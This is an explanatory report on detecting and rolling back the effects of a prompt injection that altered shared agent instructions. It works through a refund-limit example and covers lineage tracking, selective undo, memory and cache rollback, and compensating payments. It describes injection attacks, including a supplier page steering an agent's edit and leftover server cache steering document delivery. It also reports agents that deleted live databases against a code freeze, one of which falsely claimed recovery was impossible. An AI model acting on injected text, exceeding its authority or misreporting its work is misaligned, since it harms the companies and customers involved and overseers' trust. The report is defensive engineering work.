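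The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which involved real influence. They compared it with FIDES, an older system that mostly checks whether a path exists from a source to an action. FIDES raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real cases, partly because it lost track of text between sessions. NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and missed 13. It found 37 of the 40 cases that, like C's payment, needed the question about neutral text. Most of its misses involved text that agents had reworded repeatedly or recalled from memory much later.

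This is a large improvement, though the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and the answer about neutral text is only a model's prediction. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If C had read both M1 and version 43, replacing either one would leave the $500 limit in the prompt, and the tool could wrongly report that neither influenced C.

### How much lineage is enough

Both approaches depend on the log. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) simulated a company whose departments shared stored results, such as the rate at which customers leave. Some results drew on private database columns, such as income, though the final number didn't show this. The system recorded the columns behind each result (its lineage) and released the result only to departments with permission to see any sensitive columns it drew on. Blocking leaks required 75–90% of the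 lineage.

Without this check, the leak rate was 18.8% with a simple database and 25.5% with a more complex one. With the check in place but half of the columns deleted from each record, the rates were still 16.3% and 10.3%. Measured leaks reached zero when 75% of the columns were kept for the simple database and 90% for the complex one. Even with full records, the check reduced the share of requests that the store could answer using saved results from 95.8% to about 82%.

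The percentages count columns within each step, and the system blocks a result if even one forbidden column is on record, so some gaps do no harm. But an auditor tracing the $90 payment back to version 42 needs every link in the path, so losing a tenth of the reads could break the trace.

Sangaraju and Vissa treat a result as though it used every sensitive column when their software fails to extract its lineage. This is much safer than MAP-Graph's default of 0.80, but it works only if the software detects the failure. If a query goes through a database view, which is a saved query with its own name, the software may record the view's name without the private columns behind it. An agent's harness could have the same problem if it recorded the main instruction file but not the documents that file imports.

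### Keeping the set useful

Better records can reduce false marks without hiding real influence. The remedies that Shah and Kathrotia suggest for summaries include tracking the source of each claim and summarising trusted and untrusted text separately. Tracking sources is more useful for shared instructions, because it can distinguish the refund line in version 43 from the opening hours. A harness can also store an untrusted page under a name and give the model only the name, so the agent can file or forward the page without reading it. That would not have helped B if its task required understanding what the supplier had written.

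The company should use the wide method to decide what to hold back, since delaying a note by an hour for review does little harm. It can then use the narrow method, which relies on evidence of actual influence, to decide what people review first and what they undo. The survey by Wang and colleagues has a useful category for the cases in between, a "candidate" link, where content may have passed from one item to another but nobody has shown that it supports the later claim.

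Suppose D had also written a note at 10:47 about late deliveries. The wide set would include it, because D had already loaded version 43. A reviewer could trace the note's only claim to a courier's message in D's transcript, confirm that the claim had nothing to do with refunds, then release the note and record the reason.

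## Restoring the instructions and the agents that read them

Correcting the instruction file and the memory changes only what agents will read next. At 11:00, agents A, C and D already have the $500 limit in their prompts, and B still has the supplier's page in its prompt. The company therefore has to restore the agents as well as the file and the memory.

### Three ways to restore a store

The simplest repair is to return the whole store to a snapshot, a complete saved copy from one moment. Restoring the file to version 41 would lose the new opening hours and leave note M1 in the memory. If the company also restored the memory to its state at 10:00, it would remove M1 along with every legitimate note added since then.

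An entry revert undoes the change to one item, such as a line in a file or a note in a memory. Reverting the refund line leaves the opening hours as they are. But M1 is still there, and the next agent to find it may repeat C's mistake.

Selective undo removes one change and its consequences while keeping later legitimate changes. For the file, the company can use a three-way merge, which compares three versions line by line. An ordinary merge starts from a common ancestor and combines two people's edits to it, while an undo starts from the bad version. For each line, let b be the text in the bad version (42), p the text just before it (41) and c the current text (43):

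- If c = b, nobody has changed the line since the bad edit, so take p.
- If p = b, the bad edit didn't touch the line, so take c.
- If p and c both differ from b, ask a person, unless p and c already agree.

The first rule restores the $50 limit and the second keeps the new opening hours. Git's revert command works much the same way. The company saves the result as version 44 and leaves the earlier versions in the history as evidence.

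M1 has no earlier version, so the company withdraws it. The memory stops returning M1 to agents but keeps it as evidence. Ding and colleagues define recoverability in this wider sense, which covers derived state and the decisions it affected.

| Repair | Refund limit | Opening hours | Note M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the file to version 41 | $50 | Lost | Still active |
| Restore the file and the memory to 10:00 | $50 | Lost | Gone, with all other notes since 10:00 |
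| Revert the refund line | $50 | Kept | Still active |
| Selective undo over the affected set | $50 | Kept | Withdrawn |

Selective undo is only as reliable as the lineage records it uses. If the log has gaps, restoring a snapshot from before the edit is safer, because it also removes bad text that nobody has found. Staff can then compare the snapshot with the version it replaced and restore the legitimate changes one at a time.

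A snapshot is also quick to restore if somebody has chosen it in advance. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, a guide for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends returning to a version the team has marked as known-good rather than to the previous one. In the refund example, the previous version at 11:00 is 42, which introduced the problem. AWS suggests aiming to complete the rollback in under five minutes and rehearsing it every quarter. It also recommends storing each version's evaluation results with it, which would give the team some evidence that the chosen version works.

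### When a clean merge has the wrong meaning

A merge program compares only text, so it can combine two edits without reporting a conflict and still produce instructions that don't work together. The opening hours are harmless because they have nothing to do with refunds. But suppose the human editor had also seen the $500 limit at 10:30 and added a line further down: "Send refunds of $500 to $1,000 to the duty manager, and larger ones to finance." The merge keeps that line because B's edit didn't touch it. Version 44 then requires approval for a refund of $120 but doesn't name anyone who can give it. An agent might stop, ask the wrong person, or decide that small refunds don't need approval.

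The editor could also have written, in a section on damaged goods, "As with other refunds, pay up to $500 without asking." After the undo, the file would contain both limits, and an agent might follow either.

The lineage graph could easily miss both lines. A person wrote them after reading version 42 in a text editor, and the harness logs only what agents read.

Programmers have the same trouble with code, but a compiler or a test will catch some of the mistakes. A file of instructions usually has neither. Phrases such as "the limit" and "as above" also depend on other lines, but the merge treats each line separately. The person who owns the refund policy should therefore read every passage about refunds before the company saves the merge. Staff should also test the agents with amounts just above and below $50. A model can help by listing passages that seem to conflict, though it may miss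 some. Conflicts that the merge program reports are in some ways easier to handle, because a person has to look at them.

### ChronoMem

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds version control to an agent's long-term memory. The researchers built it on Google's open-source Agent Development Kit. Each time an agent writes to memory, ChronoMem appends the event to a log, saves a snapshot of the entire memory, and moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version. It does all of this in one transaction, so a crash can't leave the job half done. If version vⱼ includes the first tⱼ events, its snapshot is

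S(vⱼ) = snap(e₁, e₂, …, e_tⱼ)

The log alone would be enough to rebuild any version, but loading a snapshot is faster than replaying a long log. Keeping snapshots requires more storage.

Agents can read only the version that HEAD points to. After a rollback, a memory search should return the same results as if later versions had never existed.

Users can choose a version by its number or describe it in plain language, for example "undo the update about the Paris trip". ChronoMem stores a short description of what changed in each version, and searches these descriptions in two ways, by shared words and by similar meaning. It then combines the two rankings by giving each version the score

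score = 1/(k₀ + rank by words) + 1/(k₀ + rank by meaning)

where k₀ is usually 60. A version ranked second in both lists scores 0.0323 and narrowly beats one ranked first and fourth, which scores 0.0320. Another model then reorders the best candidates, and ChronoMem restores the top one.

Su and colleagues tested this on two adapted sets of long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent took in a whole conversation, then received a plain-language request to go back to an earlier point. It had to answer questions or write a summary as if nothing after that point had happened. The requests contained no dates or version numbers, and the researchers discarded any that didn't identify exactly one point in the conversation.

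ChronoMem usually picked the wrong version. On LoCoMo, its first choice was right 20.5% of the time, and its top five candidates included the right version 38.9% of the time. On MemoryAgentBench, its first choice was right 33.4% of the time according to the paper's results table, but 39.4% according to the text. The first choice was within two versions of the right one 31.2% of the time on LoCoMo and 58.0% on MemoryAgentBench. Real requests are likely to be vaguer than the ones in these tests.

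Answers after a ChronoMem rollback were still better than those from giving the model the full history and telling it to ignore everything after the chosen point, or from searching old memories without restoring a version. The ranges below cover three small models.

| Method | LoCoMo answers (F1 score) | MemoryAgentBench answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, with an instruction to ignore the later part | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
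| Search of old memories | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

On MemoryAgentBench, the agents answered correctly more often than ChronoMem found the right version, probably because neighbouring versions often contain the same fact. An auditor can't rely on that overlap, because restoring the version after the right one would leave M1 in place, and restoring an earlier one would lose a legitimate note. The company should instead use the right version number, which is already in its write records. If staff search in plain language, they should see what each candidate version would change before they approve one.

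ChronoMem also has no selective undo. Its history is linear, and a rollback removes every later version, so removing M1 would also remove all the notes that came after it. The event log should still contain those writes, but a company would want to copy the later snapshots before rolling back, because they are evidence.

The rule about reads can also fail if the memory uses a separate search index, because ChronoMem updates the index after the rollback on a "best-effort" basis. If that update fails, a search might still return M1. Su and colleagues also did not test the system with many agents writing at once, which is how a shared memory normally works.

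### What existing products can undo

Commercial tools mostly restore a single memory or a single session.

Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a service that saves an unchangeable revision each time a memory changes. A developer can return one memory to an earlier revision by giving that revision's identifier. When the service merges new information into an existing memory, the revision also includes the new information as it was before the merge, so an investigator can distinguish it from the merged memory. Revisions expire after 365 days by default.

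A note like M1 has only one revision, so there is no earlier version to restore. Overwriting it with the correct limit would keep its history for longer than deleting it, because revisions remain available for only 48 hours after a deletion. A program can also turn revisions off for a single request, so the harness should control that setting. Otherwise, an agent with direct access to the service could change a memory without leaving a revision.

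According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers using its shared memory stores can restore an earlier version or redact content from the history. Redaction is useful for removing a customer's personal data, but it can also destroy evidence.

Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a rewind feature in the toolkit that ChronoMem builds on. The developer picks a request, and the software undoes it and all later requests in the session. The undone requests are no longer included in the model's context but stay in the log for auditors, which is a good way to preserve evidence. However, the rewind doesn't restore state that belongs to a user or to the whole application, so rewinding D's session would not remove M1 from a shared memory. The software also restores the session in separate steps, and Google advises against rewinding a session while it is active.

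Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation, or both. Restoring only the files would leave the $500 limit in the agent's prompt, and restoring only the conversation would leave it in the file. According to Anthropic, the rewind covers changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools but not those it makes with shell commands. It also skips linked files, which appear in several places but exist only once on disk. Companies sometimes use such links to share one instruction file between projects. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

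| Feature | What it restores | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Google's memory revisions | One memory | Other memories, and agents that have already read the old text |
| Google's session rewind | One session's state and saved files | State shared across sessions, and outside systems |
| Claude Code's rewind | Files that Claude edited with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Changes from shell commands, most edits by subagents, and most edits by other sessions |

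None of these alone would repair the damage in the refund example. A company could combine them, but it would need its own record of which sessions and memories to restore.

### Agents that are already running

Saving version 44 has no effect on an agent that keeps working from an older copy. The company could send each agent a message with the right limit, which is quick and loses no work. But the wrong limit would stay in the prompt, and the poor results from telling models to ignore later history suggest that a correction may not be enough. It is safer to rewind the agent to a point before it read the bad text, then load version 44.

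| Agent | Suspect text in its prompt | Rewind to just before |
|---|---|---|
| A | Version 42 | 10:10 |
| B | The supplier's page and B's own edit | It opened the page |
| C | M1 | 10:50 |
| D | Version 43 | 10:40 |

C can keep nearly two hours of work. If A began its run at 10:10, rewinding it is the same as starting again.

The bad text may also survive in a summary. If compaction ran after A loaded version 42, A's prompt might now contain "small refunds are automatic", wording that doesn't appear in the file. The harness should rebuild the prompt from the full transcript up to the restore point, or reuse a summary from before that point. Some harnesses can reload old turns into the prompt when the agent needs them. Shah and Kathrotia recommend either removing the abandoned turns from the session history or marking them so that the agent can't reload them. Marking is better here because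 it keeps the evidence.

Rewinding an agent also erases its memory of good work. A would have no record of paying three customers, so the harness should give it a list of completed payments. That list should come from the payment records, because a summary written by A might mention the $500 limit again.

Restoring an old state can also restore a permission that has since been withdrawn. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which specifies how saved runs should restart, cites earlier work on an attack called "authority resurrection". If the company withdrew B's right to edit the instruction file at 11:00, rewinding B to its 10:00 state should not return that right. This is another reason to keep approvals and permissions in a store that the rollback doesn't change.

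### Leftovers in the server's cache

Removing text from the prompt may not be enough, because the server's saved calculations, called the key-value cache, may still include that text. If the application keeps using that cache, the model still works from the removed text.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, measured the effect of keeping a model's old cache after text is deleted from the transcript. An agent had to send a sensitive document, and the policy allowed only the finance desk to receive it. Earlier in the session, the agent had read text that named a recipient controlled by an attacker. The application then rejected that part of the conversation and deleted it from the transcript. When the agent had to decide where to send the document, the researchers gave the model the same new text with either the old cache or one rebuilt from the cleaned transcript.

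They tested seven open-weight models, with nine variations of the attack on each. The agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. The attack worked in 10 of 21 cases when the attacker's text gave a command, and in 7 of 21 when it merely stated a recipient. The researchers also replaced only the attacker's name in the cached text with neutral words of the same length, and all 25 failures disappeared, so the length of the cached text had not caused them.

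The models differed a lot. Two failed in all nine variations, two failed in some, and three never failed.

Standard rollback tools did not help. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, has a "time travel" feature that returns an agent to an earlier saved state. Zhang and Yang used it with five of the models and confirmed that the attacker's text was gone from the saved state. The document still went to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. LangGraph had worked as documented, but it doesn't restore the server's cache. In a separate test on the same five models, a warning to distrust rejected content reduced the failures from 25 to 14.

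The fix is to restore the cache along with the transcript. An application can rebuild the cache from the cleaned transcript, cut it back to the right length, or load a copy saved before the bad text arrived. All three methods stopped every failure in the tests. They also take little time because they affect only one session. In one scenario with 64 users on a server, Zhang and Yang estimate that rebuilding one session's cache would take about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds to clear and refill every user's cache. They extrapolated these times from shorter prompts.

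The problem affects only applications that keep a session's cache after a rollback. Many servers instead look up cached values by the exact text of each request, so they can't reuse values for text that has been removed. Zhang and Yang did not test the hidden caches of commercial services, and their main tests used fairly small models. Their figure of 25 of 63 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents in general would fail, but it does prove that a clean transcript is not enough to restore an agent.

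In the refund example, suppose the harness rewound C to 10:49 but kept its cache. C might go on paying $90 refunds without asking, even though its transcript would contain only the correct $50 limit. An investigator reading that transcript would probably blame the model.

If the provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest resending the whole prompt without a saved session, or adding new text at the start so that the old cached values no longer match.

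### Files and processes

Many agents work inside a sandbox that has its own files and running programs. Rewinding the conversation doesn't change these. Suppose A had started a program at 10:12 that read the refund limit once and kept it in memory. The program would keep using $500 even after the company had corrected both the file and A's prompt.

*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of its sandbox an agent needs restored after a crash. The researchers replayed tasks that agents had already solved, with one crash at a random point, and restored different parts of the earlier state. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix faults in software projects. The table gives the share of tasks that still ended correctly.

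| What the system restored | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Everything that had changed (Crab) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring files was enough on SWE-bench because the result depends mainly on the final code, but Terminal-Bench tasks often depend on programs that are still running. In an earlier test with a live model instead of a replay, restoring the conversation and files worked in only 34% of tasks. The agent sometimes noticed that something was missing and made the problem worse by trying to fix it.

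Crab sits between the agent and the model, so it can tell when each turn ends. It then checks which files and processes have changed and saves only those. A restore point is a pair

Cᵢ = (Pⱼ, Fₖ)

where Pⱼ is the latest saved state of the processes and Fₖ the latest saved state of the files. If a turn changes only a file, Crab saves the file system and pairs it with the existing process state. It makes a restore point available only when both parts are complete, so nobody can restore a half-finished one.

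This avoids a lot of work, because up to 87% of turns changed nothing that needed saving. Crab does most of the remaining saving while the agent waits for the model's next answer. With Crab, tasks took at most 1.9% longer than they would have without any crash or checkpoint. Saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long on a crowded machine.

Other systems save files and processes together. *Planarian* (2026) combines a process checkpoint with a file-system snapshot, and *DeltaBox* (2026) restores both while the sandbox is running. But *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that saving more of the system does not guarantee a safe recovery, partly because some designs restore the parts separately.

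Wu and colleagues tested recovery from crashes, not from bad edits. The latest restore point is the best one after a crash, but after a bad edit it probably contains the bad text, so the company has to use the lineage to choose an earlier one. Even a restore point that is right for an agent may bring back the wrong version of a file. If C's sandbox had its own copy of the instructions, returning it to 10:49 would remove M1 from C's prompt but put version 43, with its $500 limit, back on the disk. The harness must therefore install version 44 after it restores the sandbox and before C continues.

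### Checking that the restoration is complete

The company should first compare identifiers. In an ordinary rollback, the harness checks that the files, transcript, memory and cache all belong to the same saved moment. Selective undo creates a combination that never existed before, since version 44 is new and each agent returns to a different time. Staff therefore need to write down the state they intend to reach, and the harness can compare every store with that list:

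- Every copy of the instruction file has the hash of version 44, and any documents it imports are the right versions.
- M1 is inactive, and a search for refund limits no longer finds it.
- Each agent's prompt includes version 44, without version 42, version 43, M1 or any summary based on them.
- B's prompt no longer includes the supplier's page.
- Each agent has a new or restored cache, or a note that the provider hides it.
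- No program that started under the $500 limit is still running.

Staff can then check whether the agents behave correctly, starting with the decision that the bad edit changed. Using a stand-in for the payment system, they can ask each agent for a $120 refund, which should now need approval. They should also ask for a $40 refund, which should not need approval, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass the first test. Asking about opening hours shows whether the legitimate edit is still in place. Agent C found the wrong limit by searching the memory, so at least one of its tests should make it search again.

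One correct answer proves little, and even after 100 correct answers, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. It helps to run the same tests on a new agent that has never seen the $500 limit. If the restored agent pays without approval more often than the new one, some of the bad text has probably survived.

The company needs both kinds of check. Three of the models that Zhang and Yang tested never acted on the leftover cache, so they would have passed a behavioural test while the attacker's text was still there. A different prompt or a later version of the model might bring the problem back. But checking that the identifiers match would not reveal that version 44 requires approval for a $120 refund without naming anyone who can give it.

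## Reversing outside actions and the order of a safe rollback

Saving version 44 and restoring the agents does not recover the $720 that the company in the refund example paid out without approval, because snapshots don't cover customers' bank accounts. The company has to decide for each payment whether it can get the money back and whether it should. It also has to coordinate this work with the wider repair so that it doesn't lose evidence or let an agent pay again.

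### Which actions a company can take back

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable when the company sets its policy, before any agent acts. An agent then needs explicit authorisation for any non-compensable action. The table adds a class for records that the company owns and can change back.

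| Class | Example | What the harness logs first | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a delivery address in the company's own database | The record's identifier, the old address and the new one | Put the old address back |
| Compensable | Paying a refund | A reference number, the customer, the amount, the operation that cancels or reclaims it, and any deadline | Cancel the payment or ask for the money |
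| Partially compensable | Telling a customer by email that a refund is final | The recipient and the full text | Send a correction |
| Irreversible | Sending a customer's file to a stranger | The recipient, the contents and the approval | Nothing; warn the people affected |

Reversing even the first class of actions requires the same care as reversing a line in the instruction file. If somebody has changed the address again since the agent's edit, the harness should ask a person before restoring the old one.

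The harness has to log what it is about to do before it acts, and it should log the result afterward. If it made a payment first and crashed before writing the entry, nobody would know about the payment. The payment provider's reference number arrives only with the reply, so the harness should create its own number and send it with the request.

If an entry has no result, the outcome is unknown, and retrying a refund might pay the customer twice. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that blocks automatic replay in this situation until it has enough evidence of what happened. For a refund, the harness could check with the provider whether a payment with the refund's reference number exists.

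An action can also move from one class to another. A company may be able to cancel a refund until the provider passes it to the bank, but afterwards it can only ask the customer to return the money.

### Compensating actions

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, and often locks the data involved until the transaction finishes. This works badly for a task that takes hours, because everybody else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a task into a series of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each one a compensating transaction that undoes its effect. They called the series a saga. Either every step finishes, or the database runs

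T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

where Tⱼ is the last step that finished and Cⱼ is its compensation. The compensations run in reverse because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If an agent opens a return order and then pays a refund against it, the company should cancel the payment before it closes the order.

A compensating transaction reverses the saga's own change rather than restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings, a saga adds one, and other customers then add three, making 44. The compensating transaction subtracts one, which leaves 43. Writing 40 back into the database would also delete the other customers' three bookings.

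To make this possible, the database logs each command before acting on it, along with the compensating program's name and inputs. After a crash, it finds the last completed step that hasn't been compensated and works backwards from there. The database also needs a safe copy of the compensating programs, because a log entry is useless if its program is lost.

Agents complicate this because nobody knows in advance which steps they will take. SagaLLM, an earlier system that applied sagas to agents, relied on a model to find the inputs for each compensating call. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this because the model may make up those inputs. In the refund example, a made-up amount could lead the system to reclaim $200 from the customer who received $120. The harness has already logged the right customer and amount, so it should use those.

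Compensations can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing a second program that does the same job differently, or having a programmer correct the failure so that the saga can continue. They admit that relying on people isn't elegant, but it is practical, and the saga holds no locks while it waits.

*Agent libOS* treats a compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorisation. This is sensible because permission to pay a customer $310 does not include permission to take it back.

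Some actions have only a rough compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second letter that explains the problem, and a mistaken cheque with a stop-payment message to the bank. They give firing a missile as an example of an action that may have no compensation.

### When others have relied on the result

By the time a company discovers a bad action, other people or programs may have acted on its result. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call these later transactions the dependents of the original transaction, T. A database could undo the dependents and then everything that depended on them, but the undoing can spread out of control. Compensation reverses T's effects without undoing its dependents. It guarantees only that the data ends up consistent, not that it matches what it would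 have been if T had never happened.

Their everyday example is a customer who returns goods. The original sale may have led the shop to order more stock from its supplier and to add the customer to a mailing list. A refund doesn't undo either of these, so the shop needs a policy on both.

A rollback of shared instructions should not leave every dependent in place. It has to remove the note M1, which depends on version 42, because M1 repeats the bad limit. But if a customer has already spent a refund on a replacement, the company can't undo that purchase.

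Reclaiming money can do more harm than the original payment. Suppose a company sends a customer $310, and that evening the bank lets a $300 rent payment through because the account now has enough in it. If the company takes back the $310 the next day, its two transactions cancel out, but the rent has already been paid, so the customer may be overdrawn and owe a fee.

Korth and colleagues have a useful concept for this. Two sequences of operations X and Y commute if the order makes no difference to the result:

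X ∘ Y ≡ Y ∘ X

Two deposits commute because their order doesn't affect the result, but a deposit doesn't commute with a rent payment that goes through only when the balance is high enough. Compensation is safest when everything that has happened since the original action would have gone the same way without it. This becomes less likely the longer a company waits to compensate, and when several agents are working at once. The five-plane paper warns that compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

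### Holding actions until they pass a check

Stopping a bad action before it leaves the company is usually easier than reversing it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents software that sits between an agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction. File changes go into a private copy, which the paper calls shadow state, where only the agent can see them. Messages, payments and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results each change or action drew on.

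At the end of the task, Cordon checks everything together. The condition for letting a transaction T take effect is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here Cₜ combines what the user currently wants, what the agent is authorized to do, and the company's policy. E is the set of outside actions, which must all still be waiting. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo. If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the changes into the real files and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

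Checking the whole task matters because each step can look harmless on its own. For example, an agent might read a server log that contains a secret key, summarise the log, and prepare a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are both routine, but together they could leak the key.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, built by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as mass deletion or an edit to a sensitive file. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of the existing defences stopped 14, missed 26, and detected five only after the damage was done. Cordon stopped all 45 in time. The perfect score is less impressive because the same people designed both the tasks and the checks, but the comparison supports the argument that defences which check one step at a time miss many harmful actions.

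The delay depends on what happens when Cordon asks for approval.

| Setting | Mean time per task | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | |
| Every request approved | 31.35 s | +22.7% |
| Some approved, some rejected | 31.12 s | +21.8% |
| Risky requests rejected | 23.64 s | −7.5% |

Rejection saves time because the agent stops early. Chen and colleagues also report that Cordon makes tasks about 25–28% faster, but this figure excludes time spent waiting for approval. Approvals seem to have taken only about 12 seconds per task, judging by the two sets of figures. A manager in a meeting would take much longer, so the actual delay depends mostly on how quickly people respond.

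Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success rate on samples of two ordinary benchmarks. The agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% both ways on Terminal-Bench. The researchers do not report how many approvals these tasks needed, which a company would want to know before installing Cordon.

Cordon can also undo local changes. In 15 trials with failed tasks, it restored the files in about four milliseconds, and the work could continue every time. Git's reset command alone worked in none of the trials. With an extra clean-up, it worked in 12 and failed when file permissions had changed. But Cordon cannot recall an action after releasing it, and its guarantees do not cover tools whose effects it can't observe.

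In the refund example, a system like this could have intervened at two points. One of Cordon's rules bars untrusted text from justifying a sensitive local change unless the change passes validation. This would have stopped B's edit if the company had listed the refund rule as sensitive. The system could also have stopped A's first payment, but only if the checker kept its own copy of the refund policy. A checker that read the limit from version 42 would have approved all three of A's refunds.

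*Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the effects of each cycle of work spread only after validation. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services must change too, because most are designed for people, who make few requests and usually intend them. It proposes that services accept an identifier for the agent's task, so that one request can revert every change made during the task, and that they treat some changes as tentative until the agent confirms them. For live websites, where nobody can take back a submitted form, Shah and Kathrotia point to harnesses that use a learned model of the site to predict an action's effects before taking it.

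A simple delay would have worked well here. If the company had held every refund over $50 for an hour, all four would still have been in the outbox at 11:00, because A made its first payment after 10:10. Customers would have waited an hour longer, but the company would not have needed a sophisticated checker. But a delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and Anthropic took months to find some of its own incidents.

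### Wrong answers about recovery

A company that believes recovery is impossible may not try it. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit, a software platform, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database had records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, it also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and later wrote that it had worked.

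Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. It is unclear why the agent gave the wrong answer, but it may have produced a plausible sentence without checking what backups existed. Lemkin later told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements.

A case from April 2026 is better documented because the cloud provider, Railway, published its own account. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A single request to Railway removed the database and the backups stored on the same volume (a virtual disk). More than 30 hours later, according to another report in the AI Incident Database, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

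*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. This time the provider, not the agent, was pessimistic at first about recovery. Railway is changing its website so that existing backups no longer look unavailable.

When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, they had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, the interface for other software, were immediate and irreversible. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that agents tend to use the API, whereas the company had built many of its protections into the website. Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

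After a loss like this, a company should stop writing to the damaged storage, ask the provider what copies exist, and try the restoration on a separate copy. If the company rebuilds the database in the same place because an agent reported that the old one was gone, it could overwrite data that was still recoverable.

### The ten steps of a rollback

In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that tests reversing an agent's outside actions after the permission for them has lapsed. The order below is therefore based mainly on what each step needs from the steps before it.

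1. **Stop the writers.** At 11:00, the company pauses all four agents, blocks edits to the instruction file and the memory, and holds outgoing payments and messages. It should pause the agents instead of shutting them down, because a shutdown loses whatever their programs have in working memory.
2. **Copy the evidence.** This includes every version of the file, the memory, the transcripts, the audit log, the payment queue and the state of the paused agents. The most fragile items come first, such as the supplier's page, which its owner could change at any moment. Someone outside the repair team keeps the hashes.
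3. **Find the affected set.** The auditor works from the copies, so later repairs can't change the result.
4. **Choose the restore point.** For the file, this means the text of version 44. For each agent, it is the moment before it read suspect text.
5. **Restore the store.** The company saves version 44 and withdraws M1.
6. **Restart or clear the agents.** They load the restored file and a list of payments already made. Shah and Kathrotia note that a resumed agent can receive a fresh single-use token for an old approval, so the company also checks its count of how often agents have used each one.
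7. **Compensate for outside actions.** A person reviews each of the four refunds under the correct rule.
8. **Test.** The agents handle trial requests with a stand-in for the payment system.
9. **Readmit the agents in stages.** Each agent starts with read access, then regains the right to write, and finally the right to pay. B comes last and no longer has permission to edit the refund rule.
10. **Log the rollback.** The entry lists who ordered it, what they restored, which edits they discarded and which outside effects they left in place. Staff open this entry at the first step and close it at the end.

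Some compensations have deadlines, so the first step includes holding payments. If a payment is already on its way and the provider will accept a cancellation for only five more minutes, the company should save the payment record and cancel at once.

### What happens when the steps change places

Suppose the company saved version 44 at 11:00 but left the agents running. D still has the $500 limit in its prompt. At 11:03 it opens the file to add a delivery rule, notices that the refund limit is different, and changes it back to $500. Staff see the change and conclude that the restoration failed or that an attacker is still inside. A also keeps paying refunds, so the affected set grows while the auditor is trying to list it.

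Restoring before copying does less obvious damage. If the company rewound C to 10:49 first, it could lose the exact prompt and cached calculations that C had when it paid the $90. Without them, investigators could not rerun that decision with and without M1, and would have to guess whether the note caused it. As with the container resets in the OpenAI case, the payment would remain, but some of the evidence explaining it would be lost.

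Agents restarted before the store is restored would load version 43 again. Compensating before finding the affected set would probably reach A's three customers but miss C's.

Readmitting all four agents at once may serve waiting customers sooner, but if a $200 refund then goes out without approval, staff must investigate four agents instead of one and start again from the first step.

### Who may order a rollback, and how people can abuse it

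A rollback changes shared instructions, so it needs authorization like any other edit. Any member of staff, or an automatic monitor, should be able to pause the agents, because a mistaken pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. Restoring the text should require approval from the rule's owner, who for the refund limit might be the finance manager. A different person should control the evidence, since the manager who gave B its permissions has a reason to want the incident closed without difficult questions.

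An agent may propose a rollback but should not be able to order one. If nobody with authority is awake, the person on call could restore a version that the owner approved in advance for emergencies, and the owner could review the rollback in the morning.

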